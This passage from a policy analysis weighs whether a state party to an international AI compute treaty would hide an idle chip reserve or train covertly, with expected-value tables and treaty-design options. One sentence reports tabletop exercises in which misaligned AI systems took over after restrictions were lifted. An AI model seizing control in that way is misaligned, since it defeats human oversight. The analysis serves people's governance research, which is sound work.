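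Detection could also improve over time. Another member of the project says that by 2040 in the scenario they would be very confident that no covert project existed, thanks to lie detectors and to methods that let AI systems verify compliance without revealing private information. A state that expected this would want to train early. Lie detectors would also threaten an idle reserve, because inspectors could question a warehouse manager as easily as a cluster engineer. The reserve's advantage in secrecy could therefore disappear in the later years of a treaty.

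### A simple comparison

Let *r* be the chance that an idle reserve stays hidden, *c* the chance that the treaty collapses, and *G* the gain the reserve brings at collapse. Let *t* be the chance that covert training stays hidden and *V* the gain from the training. Ignoring any punishment, the reserve is worth more if

*r* × *c* × *G* > *t* × *V*

Suppose that over ten years an idle reserve has an 80% chance of staying hidden, covert training has a 50% chance, and the treaty has a 50% chance of collapsing. The expected gain is then 0.4 × *G* from the reserve and 0.5 × *V* from covert training, so the reserve is worth more if the gain at collapse (*G*) is more than 1.25 times the gain from training (*V*). Running 500,000 H100s takes 650 to 750 megawatts, and a state might consider the assumed 50% chance of hiding that for ten years optimistic. If the chance were 30%, the gain at collapse would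 only have to be more than 0.75 times the gain from training.

The formula slightly undervalues the reserve because it requires ten years of secrecy even if the treaty collapses in the third. If the annual chances of discovery and collapse are each constant, the chance that collapse comes before discovery is about 45% instead of 40%, which lowers the threshold from 1.25 to 1.1.

A state also has to consider what happens if inspectors find the chips. Let *L* be the loss from being caught, through sanctions, an attack or the end of a treaty the state was benefiting from. The comparison becomes

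*r* × *c* × *G* − (1 − *r*) × *L* > *t* × *V* − (1 − *t*) × *L*

The table shows how large the gain at collapse must be, as a multiple of the gain from training, for the reserve to be the state's best choice.

| Chance of collapse | No penalty | Penalty half the gain from training | Penalty equal to the gain from training | Penalty twice the gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
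| 25% | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A moderate penalty makes the reserve more attractive relative to covert training, because inspectors are more likely to detect training than a reserve. But once the penalty equals the gain from training, training is worth nothing on average, and the state's best alternative to the reserve is honest compliance. Heavier penalties then lower the value of the reserve but not of compliance, so the thresholds in the last column rise again.

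The chance of collapse matters at least as much as the penalty. A 50% chance of collapse over ten years is about 6.7% a year, or 29% over five years and 75% over twenty. A government planning five years ahead therefore has much less reason to store chips than one planning for twenty, although inspectors would also have more time to find chips stored for the longer period.

A reserve could save the state almost no time when the treaty collapses. If the state still has 10 million usable declared chips, its reserve saves less than two days, which is too little to justify storing chips in any row of the table. If the treaty or a rival has taken the declared chips away, the reserve could save months.

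### Running chips are also there at collapse

The comparison still favours the reserve too much. If the treaty collapses, a state that has been training in secret also has chips, already installed in a working cluster, so it can benefit from both the secret training and the breakout.

Let *k* be the value of the running cluster at collapse divided by the value of the idle reserve. Covert training is then worth *t* × (*V* + *c* × *k* × *G*). If the two differed only in wear, with 39% of the running chips and 90% of the stored ones still working, *k* would be about 0.43. For the reserve to be worth more, the gain at collapse would then have to be at least 1.7 times the gain from training, up from 1.25. If the cluster and the reserve were equally valuable at collapse, the gain at collapse would have to be 3.3 times the gain from training. If the cluster were 1.6 times as valuable as the reserve,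 the reserve would never be the better choice at these odds.

A value above 1 is plausible because stored chips that take four months to activate may save no time on a Grok 4-sized run, whereas a secret cluster could begin the run on the first day or have finished it already. A state that had been training covertly might also have a better model than its rivals before the race resumed.

A penalty for being caught restores part of the case for the reserve. If the two fleets are equally valuable when the treaty collapses and the penalty equals the gain from covert training, the threshold falls from 3.3 to 1.3. An idle reserve's main advantage is a lower chance of being caught, so it suits a state that fears punishment.

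### Running a few chips and storing the rest

A state could keep a reserve and train covertly at the same time by running 2% of its hidden chips and leaving the rest in crates. Ten thousand H100s would use no more power than many factories do. At the assumed speed, they could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft, in 3.3 days. They could do more than 100 such runs a year, enough for many small tests of training methods. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them four and a half years, so the state would have to save its largest runs for the breakout.

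Running experiments covertly before the treaty collapsed would shorten the breakout. At OpenAI's ratio of experiment compute to final-run compute, a project that ended in a Grok 4-sized run would need about 5.1 million chip-months of experiments. A state that had lost its declared chips and did all this work after the collapse would need nearly seven months, even with 500,000 hidden chips and 100,000 new ones a month. Ten thousand covert chips running for ten years would complete 1.2 million chip-months of this work beforehand and shorten the breakout by about a month.

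Finishing all the experiments in ten years would require about 43,000 running chips, less than a tenth of the reserve. The breakout would then take about one month instead of seven. The running chips would use roughly 60 megawatts, and at a failure rate of 9% a year the state would need about 39,000 replacements from the crates over the decade. These figures hold only if experiments from the early years are still useful at the end, which is doubtful if methods change. One month is also optimistic because some training problems appear only at full scale.

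Covert training could expose the reserve, because inspectors who found the small cluster would soon look for a larger stock of chips. If each had an 80% chance of staying hidden on its own, and finding the cluster always led to the reserve, running the cluster would cut the reserve's chance of staying hidden from 80% to 64%. Ignoring penalties, the experiments would then have to raise the state's gain when the treaty collapsed by more than 25% to be worthwhile. Cutting the breakout from seven months to one would probably do so if rivals need several months to restart, but saving one month might not. A government could reduce the risk by using separate staff and suppliers for the two projects, but this would take more people and so give inspectors more potential informants.

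Secret experiments would be worth much more under the MIRI draft, which restricts research on training methods, than under Plan A, where companies could do much of the same work legally.

### Starting late

A state could also leave all its chips off for years and start training in secret before the treaty ends. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a third each year, as assumed earlier, 500,000 chips would need 21.7 months for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP at the start of the treaty, but five years later they could reach the same capability in just under three months. Chips are easiest to detect while running, and these would run for a much shorter time. Gan's model also finds that a follower that starts later in a pause needs less time to catch up.

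How much the state loses by waiting depends on the treaty. If the treaty freezes legal capabilities, a model trained in the sixth year can be as far ahead of the rival's as one trained in the first. Under Plan A the legal limit on capabilities keeps rising, so by the sixth year the same model might be ordinary. But a freeze on research might stop the improvement in algorithms that made waiting attractive, unless the state finds better methods in secret.

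Better algorithms could eventually make a reserve useful even if the treaty doesn't collapse. Alexander's third-biggest risk for Plan A, after collapse and hidden compute, is that AI systems that now take a city-sized data centre to train may later need only a university's hardware. He writes in Astral Codex Ten that a deal without trust would then be impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. In a discussion with the AI Futures Project, one participant imagines that Washington and Beijing both know an extremely efficient algorithm for superintelligence. Each could secretly run it on hidden chips, and the treaty would hold only if each government feared the result enough not to run it, even while suspecting that the other might. At that point, a state could turn a reserve built as insurance against collapse into a covert project within months.

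A state could also switch because it saw a collapse coming. Treaties rarely end overnight. Japan gave two years' notice before the naval limits lapsed, and Iran waited more than a year after the American withdrawal before exceeding its limits. If stored chips take four months to activate, a state that began four months before the end would face no delay. But its rival would be watching closely in those months, and trucks arriving at a large unused building might end the treaty early.

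### Is a hidden fleet too small to matter?

There is a good case that neither strategy would achieve much under Plan A. Friedman notes that the plan seeks declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute. In the scenario, the covert project has 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has 200 million at the start of 2029, about half of them used for AI research and development, so the project has 0.5% as much research compute as everyone else.

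One reader of the scenario calculated that its covert project would not reach superintelligence until about 2044, although the pause begins in 2030, roughly a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. The reader asked why a project with access to published algorithms would need more than ten years to do one year's work. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that compute is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it. Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute gives a similar date. With 0.5% of the compute, research would run at about 7% of full speed, so a year's work would take 14 years. If speed rose in proportion to compute, the same work would take 200 years. Neither calculation includes the help the project would get from leaked algorithms, which could shorten the time.

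The argument is weaker for a treaty that shrinks legal compute. In the same debate, an *AI 2040* author accepted that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A, but said it might gain one in a world that had dismantled its chip industry. He suggested that by 2040 the project might have made its algorithms ten or even a hundred times as efficient and be a few years from fully automating AI research. A critic replied that spies would be more than 70% likely to uncover the project, that a government which had destroyed its own chip-making machines would then bomb it, and that most of the chips would fail within about five years. The 70% figure is only the critic's impression. Chip failure affects running chips far more than stored ones, so in that world it favours the reserve.

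The hidden fleet would also matter under Plan A if declared chips were suddenly lost. If each side destroyed the other's declared chips when the deal broke down, 500,000 surviving hidden chips, previously 0.25% of the total, might become one of the largest working fleets anywhere. A covert project that had looked hopeless during the treaty, but had survived until the breakdown, could then lead the race.

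### If China means to cheat anyway

Some critics think this calculation is irrelevant because China would cheat under any treaty. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) claim that Beijing wants AI arms control partly because it "intends to cheat". They argue that American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies ignored it. They also think China is behind in AI models and hardware and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it caught up. They want the United States to deny China chips and other technology on its own, without a treaty.

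The article supports its claim about Beijing's intentions with China's record on trade agreements and with two historical comparisons, Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a closed government can break a treaty on a huge scale. But Russia seems to have stayed close to the New START limits for years, and the United States, not Iran, was the first to leave the 2015 nuclear deal. Past behaviour justifies planning for Chinese cheating, but it isn't evidence that Beijing has made a decision about a treaty that nobody has written. According to a note at the end, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section in which the article argues that AI is almost impossible to verify.

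If Dodge and Hochberg are right, China would be more likely to train in secret than to store chips. A state that joins a treaty to overtake its rival needs to make progress while the rival is paused, and stored chips produce none. Their account of Versailles also supports this view. Other governments knew that Germany was breaking the treaty but lacked the will to punish it, so Germany gained little by hiding its violations well. This case matches the no-penalty column of the table, where training does best. The right response to this kind of cheating is a credible penalty, which the critics doubt that democracies can sustain.

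The reader on the AI Futures Project's blog argues that because a treaty slows America, China would win by signing it and continuing a covert project, whatever happened to the project. But China would also benefit from a slower America if it complied honestly, and it would lose that benefit if inspectors caught it cheating and the United States went back to racing. The more China gained from the slowdown, the more it would lose by being caught, and the stronger the case would be for keeping any hidden chips idle.

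Others expect neither government to cheat, because a treaty this strict would exist only if both were afraid of AI. One reply in the debate about Plan A is that fear would make them set a lower limit but would not remove the incentive to exceed it, since each side would still gain power from an AI slightly stronger than the other's. Governments sometimes keep promises they would gain from breaking, but any estimate of how often they would do so here is a guess, including for Washington.

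### When each strategy pays

An idle reserve is the better choice for a state that expects the treaty to collapse, expects to lose its declared chips when it does, and would suffer badly if inspectors caught it. Under the MIRI draft, a cautious government that wanted insurance could fit this description. It would do even better to run a few thousand of the chips, unless it thought that running them would expose the rest. A state that could quickly take back its declared chips has little reason to keep a hidden reserve.

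Covert training is worthwhile if the state expects the treaty to last, sees a way to use a better model while the treaty is in force, and doubts that its rival would punish a violation. Published algorithms would help, but the project would need far more than 500,000 chips to keep up with AI developed legally under Plan A, so the state would be betting on a breakthrough in methods. The state would also do better to start early, before inspectors had better tools.

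For Plan A, the view that neither strategy matters much is the most convincing of the three while the treaty holds. It is no longer convincing once the declared chips are gone, and with even odds of a breakdown within ten years, a rival has to plan for that possibility.

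## Can a treaty be designed so that a hidden reserve gains little?

A treaty can make a hidden reserve nearly worthless by leaving each side with millions of declared chips that it can use the moment the treaty ends. But those chips would make the race that follows much faster. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo imagines a deal that begins in 2029, when superintelligence is a year away. If companies keep building data centres and the deal fails in 2033, he thinks the remaining progress to superintelligence might take only a month. He says the world might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute by the time a deal broke down.

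Destroying the declared chips or putting them out of reach would slow that race, but hidden chips would then be a large share of those still available. In the worked cases, 500,000 hidden chips saved their owner less than two days if it still had 10 million declared chips, and months if it had none.

Both problems have come up in the AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In roughly two games, governments restricted compute for several years without seeing what companies did with it. A new administration then lifted the restrictions, development sped up and misaligned AI systems took over. In about four of some hundred games, governments had shut down most data centres by the end, but the United States, China or both were running a covert project on smuggled chips. The games ended before the players learned whether the covert project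 would win. The outcomes depend on the players' assumptions, so they are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it would.

### Building within the rival's reach

Plan A lets compute grow but is meant to have the new chips destroyed if the deal fails. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its new ones in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal broke down, Chinese forces could quickly seize the Mongolian sites and American forces the Canadian ones. The owners could not defend the sites, so they would destroy the chips before leaving.

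The plan deliberately puts the sites close to the rival. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, argues that if they were further away, the two countries might fight over them, one side might keep its chips, or both might decide that destroying them would cost too much. Data centres at home would be even more dangerous. China would have to fire missiles at Virginia to destroy them, which he thinks could easily lead to a world war.

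He would add a technical safeguard that lets new chips work only while they keep receiving codes from the rival country. He recommends using both methods because politicians may distrust a safeguard that somebody could hack. The codes would also help against a reserve built from new chips, since a chip diverted from the factory would soon stop working, but they would not affect chips made before the deal.

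The owner might also save some chips instead of wrecking them all. If the United States had 50 million chips in Mongolia and removed 1% in time, it would have 500,000 left, the same as the middle case for a hidden reserve. But Mongolia borders only Russia and China, so the Americans would have to fly out 62,500 servers during a crisis. If they removed them gradually over several years, inspectors would probably notice the shortfall.

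### How large should an agreed reserve be?

After the destruction, each side would fall back on chips the deal had set aside in cold storage. Under the proposal, these stores would hold a smaller, less frightening amount of compute, divided in proportion to the balance of power before the deal. The proposal doesn't specify an amount, so the sizes below are assumptions.

If each side had an agreed reserve of 1 million chips, a cheater with another 500,000 hidden chips would have a 50% advantage. If each had 5 million, the same 500,000 would give a 10% advantage. The table applies these cases to a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP at the chip speed assumed earlier, with all chips starting on the first day and no new ones arriving.

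| Agreed reserve on each side | Cheater's advantage in chips | Honest side's run | Cheater's run | Head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only the cheater has chips | Never | 21.7 months | – |
| 1 million | 50% | 10.9 months | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| 2 million | 25% | 5.4 months | 4.3 months | 1.1 months |
| 5 million | 10% | 2.2 months | 2.0 months | 6 days |
| 10 million | 5% | 33 days | 31.5 days | Less than 2 days |

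Raising the agreed reserve from 1 million to 5 million cuts the cheater's head start from 3.6 months to six days. Both sides would then finish in about two months, whereas the honest side would need eleven with the smaller reserve. Even a hidden reserve of 1.5 million would gain the cheater only about two weeks if the agreed reserve were 5 million.

If reserves were set in proportion to the earlier balance of power, they would be unequal. Suppose the United States kept 5 million chips and China kept 1 million. With 500,000 hidden chips, China would have 30% as many as the United States instead of 20%, and its run would still take more than three times as long as an American one. Hiding chips would not put China ahead, but it might appeal to a government that was unhappy with its share. Unequal reserves would also give China less reason to sign.

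The agreed reserve is useful only if it survives the crisis. If a rival knew where the chips were and bombed them first, a hidden reserve would be as valuable as it would be without an agreed one. Each side would therefore want to keep its chips in several well-protected places at home, unlike the data centres in Mongolia and Canada.

### Would either side accept the destruction or carry it out?

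Kokotajlo expects destroying the data centres to do more damage as more of the economy comes to depend on AI. He wants the damage to be large enough that no government would do it over a tariff dispute. But a threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would badly hurt the government making it. In an interview with him, Luisa Rodriguez raised the researcher Tom Davidson's argument that a government that launches nuclear weapons can expect retaliation, but one that breaks a compute deal might bet that its rival would rather keep its own data centres than punish the violation.

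Kokotajlo accepts that this could happen. In his example, safety research has gone well for several years, and a new American president lets companies use AI to improve AI. Other countries are worried, but not enough to wreck their economies, so they do nothing. He thinks this would still be better than no deal, because the world would have gained years to prepare, and governments that expected to lose everything would still act. His answer depends on governments judging the danger correctly, and he says his biggest worry about the plan is that regulators will get this wrong.

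A hidden reserve becomes important only if the chip destruction works and the agreed reserves are small. If nobody carries out the destruction, both sides keep declared fleets so large that a hidden reserve hardly matters.

A critic debating the plan with the AI Futures Project points out that radar can detect a nuclear launch, but warning of a dangerous AI project would come from experts who often disagree. Either government might also trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI, and the critic suggests that Beijing could refuse to sign for fear of an unstable American president. Kokotajlo replies that he would welcome a better way to settle disputes, and that even this loose arrangement would be better than none.

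Friedman thinks the exposed data centres could make a crisis worse. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike let their owners wait, but data centres beside a rival's territory would tempt the rival to seize them and pressure the owner to use them before losing them. A hidden reserve would add to the problem, because a state with one would lose less if the data centres were destroyed and so would risk less by acting first. Agreed reserves on both sides would remove much of that advantage.

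Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations instead of countries with interests of their own. Kokotajlo says other countries could take their place, and that many would want to because hosting would give them influence. A host might inspect the data centres or own a share of them. It could also destroy the chips on its soil, which would give a third government the power to set off a collapse. Mongolia would also have to accept that Chinese troops might enter if the deal broke down. The coded chips avoid this problem, so they may be the easier half of the scheme to negotiate.

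### Stopping construction instead

Davidson would ban new data centres and let algorithms improve. If the deal failed, both sides would have to build more data centres before the race could reach full speed. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers his own plan, partly because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks new methods are more likely than larger versions of familiar models to break safety techniques. Extra compute would let developers use safer methods that might be ten times less efficient.

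Davidson's version would limit the gain from a hidden reserve fairly well in the early years, without destroying any chips. China would still have the 18 million H100-equivalents assumed for 2029, so 500,000 hidden ones would add less than 3%. The danger would grow as algorithms improved. At the rate assumed earlier, after ten years 500,000 chips could do what would have taken 29 million at the start, and their owner might no longer need to wait for the treaty to collapse.

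### Gathering the chips under watch

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted does not depend on legal compute continuing to grow. The notes to the closely related draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website explain how chips would be consolidated. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners, if their own government and an international agency monitored them. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers do. The chips could run older AI models or do other permitted work. If a chip wasn't safe to use, inspectors would check that it stayed off.

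This leaves many declared chips at home and ready to use, so a state that expelled the inspectors would have little need for a hidden reserve. The draft relies on the other parties to stop such a state, and the notes point out that chips in known places are easier to destroy. If the other parties destroyed the declared chips, the violator would have only its hidden chips left.

The number of chips a state could hide would depend partly on how quickly the treaty took effect. According to the notes, intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100-equivalents. One option is to have states declare and consolidate every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days, and those with more than 10,000 within another 30. However, a staged schedule could give states more opportunity to hide chips, according to the notes. Fifty-one clusters just below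 10,000 would hold about 500,000 chips, enough to make up the whole middle case, and the first two stages would not cover them.

Under the draft, parties to the treaty could normally buy AI chips, but sales of the machines that make them would have no presumption of approval. The notes in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies explain that a country might join, build up a chip industry and then withdraw. A country whose factories made 100,000 chips a month would match a hidden reserve of 500,000 in five months and could go on producing. The draft would also bar sales of chips and equipment to countries outside the treaty, so a country that left would lose its foreign suppliers.

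But restricting the equipment makes hidden chips more valuable, because a reserve saves more time for a state that makes few new ones. The restriction is probably still worthwhile in a long treaty, because hidden chips age while a chip industry can keep making new ones.

### Limits that are easy to reverse

Scher and Thiergart describe a way for data centres to serve customers without being able to take part in large training runs. Operators would divide the chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Answering users' questions sends little data out of a group, but training one model across many groups requires constantly exchanging large updates. They think this would need only minor modifications to existing technology. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code.

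A state could probably undo a minor modification quickly too. If operators had slowed the connections by changing settings, the state could restore the settings within hours of expelling the inspectors. If they had removed cables and switches, replacing them would take four months under the assumptions of the earlier example.

A cheater could avoid that delay by hiding network equipment instead of chips. Enough equipment to reconnect 1 million declared chips would make twice as much compute available for training as a hidden reserve of 500,000 chips. Switches have many ordinary uses, and a register of AI chips would not list them. A treaty that relied on slow connections would therefore have to count network equipment too.

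The table compares several limits on declared chips. The times are rough judgements that assume the state keeps its buildings and staff.

| Limit on declared chips | What the state does to undo it | Time needed | What a hidden reserve adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring only | Expels inspectors | Days | Very little |
| Slow connections, by settings | Changes the settings | Hours to days | Very little |
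| Chips switched off | Restores power and tests them | Weeks | Little |
| Slow connections, by removing equipment | Obtains and installs replacements | Months | Most of a short run |
| Chips abroad or locked by the rival | Replaces the chips | A year or more | Months |
| Chips destroyed and factories closed | Rebuilds the industry | Many years | Almost everything |

Reversible limits are easier to sign because each government knows it can recover if the other cheats. Friedman therefore recommends reversible concessions and a gradual start with narrow obligations. But if a state can reverse a limit in days, its rival has only days to notice and respond.

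### Warning instead of limits

An agreement could also leave both sides free to develop AI and require them only to announce what they are doing. The article in War on the Rocks describes an example in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size in advance and forbid undeclared ones. Companies and cloud providers would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access if they did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and on the consequences.

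Under this agreement, a hidden reserve would be useful mainly for an undeclared run. A rival with many more chips already in use could match such a run quickly, without first restarting a paused programme. But an agreement without limits would not slow the development that both Plan A and the MIRI draft are meant to restrain.

According to the article, both governments would want such a bargain only if they expected to keep developing AI and neither thought a small lead would become permanent. Each would also have to believe that an emergency effort to catch up could harm it more than secrecy would help it. A country in the lead that expected its advantage to last would have little reason to give warning. Monitoring could also show how quickly a country can mobilise its chips and where its bottlenecks are. A rival would need this information to estimate the country's breakout time, so the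 country might refuse to provide it.

A treaty with limits could provide some warning by requiring a notice period, which Friedman also recommends. If a state had to give six months' notice before withdrawing, and inspectors watched its declared chips until the last day, a rival that needed three months to restart its programme would be ready in time. The departing state could use the six months to install its hidden chips, but its rival would be looking for them.

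A state can leave a treaty without waiting out the notice period. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice before withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Parties to a compute treaty could agree that leaving without notice counts as a breakout, so that they lose no time arguing about what it means.

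### Estimating what a hidden fleet could do

If legal research stops, governments will become less sure over time what a covert project could achieve. A member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team discusses one response, in which an international authority would run a closely supervised project with only as many chips as it thinks a covert project might have. He is undecided about it. Sometimes he sees it as ordinary security testing, and sometimes as a dangerous reaction to a covert project that may not exist, because the authority might itself build the system the treaty is meant to prevent.

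The results would depend heavily on how many chips the project received. The same researcher's highest estimate of undetected chips is 50 times the lowest, so a project that received the highest number could make a covert effort look far more dangerous than it was.

Plan A would partly avoid this problem because legal projects would keep showing what a given amount of compute can do. Kokotajlo says governments could adjust the speed of those projects to stay ahead of a covert one. The legal projects could not go as fast as possible, because the covert project would be copying their methods.

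Governments would not need to train a powerful model to estimate how long an idle reserve would take to activate. They could take a few thousand sealed servers out of storage, install them in an empty building and time how long the cluster took to pass a standard test. This would give a better estimate than the records of a few commercial projects. It would also give everyone involved practice in activating a reserve.

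### Do open reserves reassure or prepare for exit?

The United States and Russia accepted each other's openly held warhead reserves for decades. Openly held chip reserves may be less reassuring, because the first side to finish a training run could gain a permanent lead. Each government would therefore want to be able to start using its reserve on the same day as its rival. If one asked to replace old chips with newer ones, the other might see the request as preparation to leave the treaty.

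The treaty could make the open reserves slow to use, for example by storing the chips and their network equipment in different places. If activation took four months, neither side could leave the treaty and use its open reserve right away. But the delay would make a hidden reserve more valuable again, because a cheater with 500,000 hidden chips ready to run could complete three Grok 4-sized runs in those four months. If the open reserves could start at once, the honest side could match the first of those runs within days using 5 million chips.

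Under the cold-store proposal, the stores could be filled partly with things that would help a country after a collapse without helping it race, such as models with strong safety features and large numbers of chips with such a model built into the hardware that could run only that model. A government could then keep the AI services its economy depended on. However, these chips could not train a new model, so they would not reduce the advantage of a hidden reserve of ordinary chips. If the stores held nothing else, a state with 500,000 hidden H100s might be the only one able to begin a large training run. The stores would also need several million ordinary chips, which anyone who wanted to race could use too.
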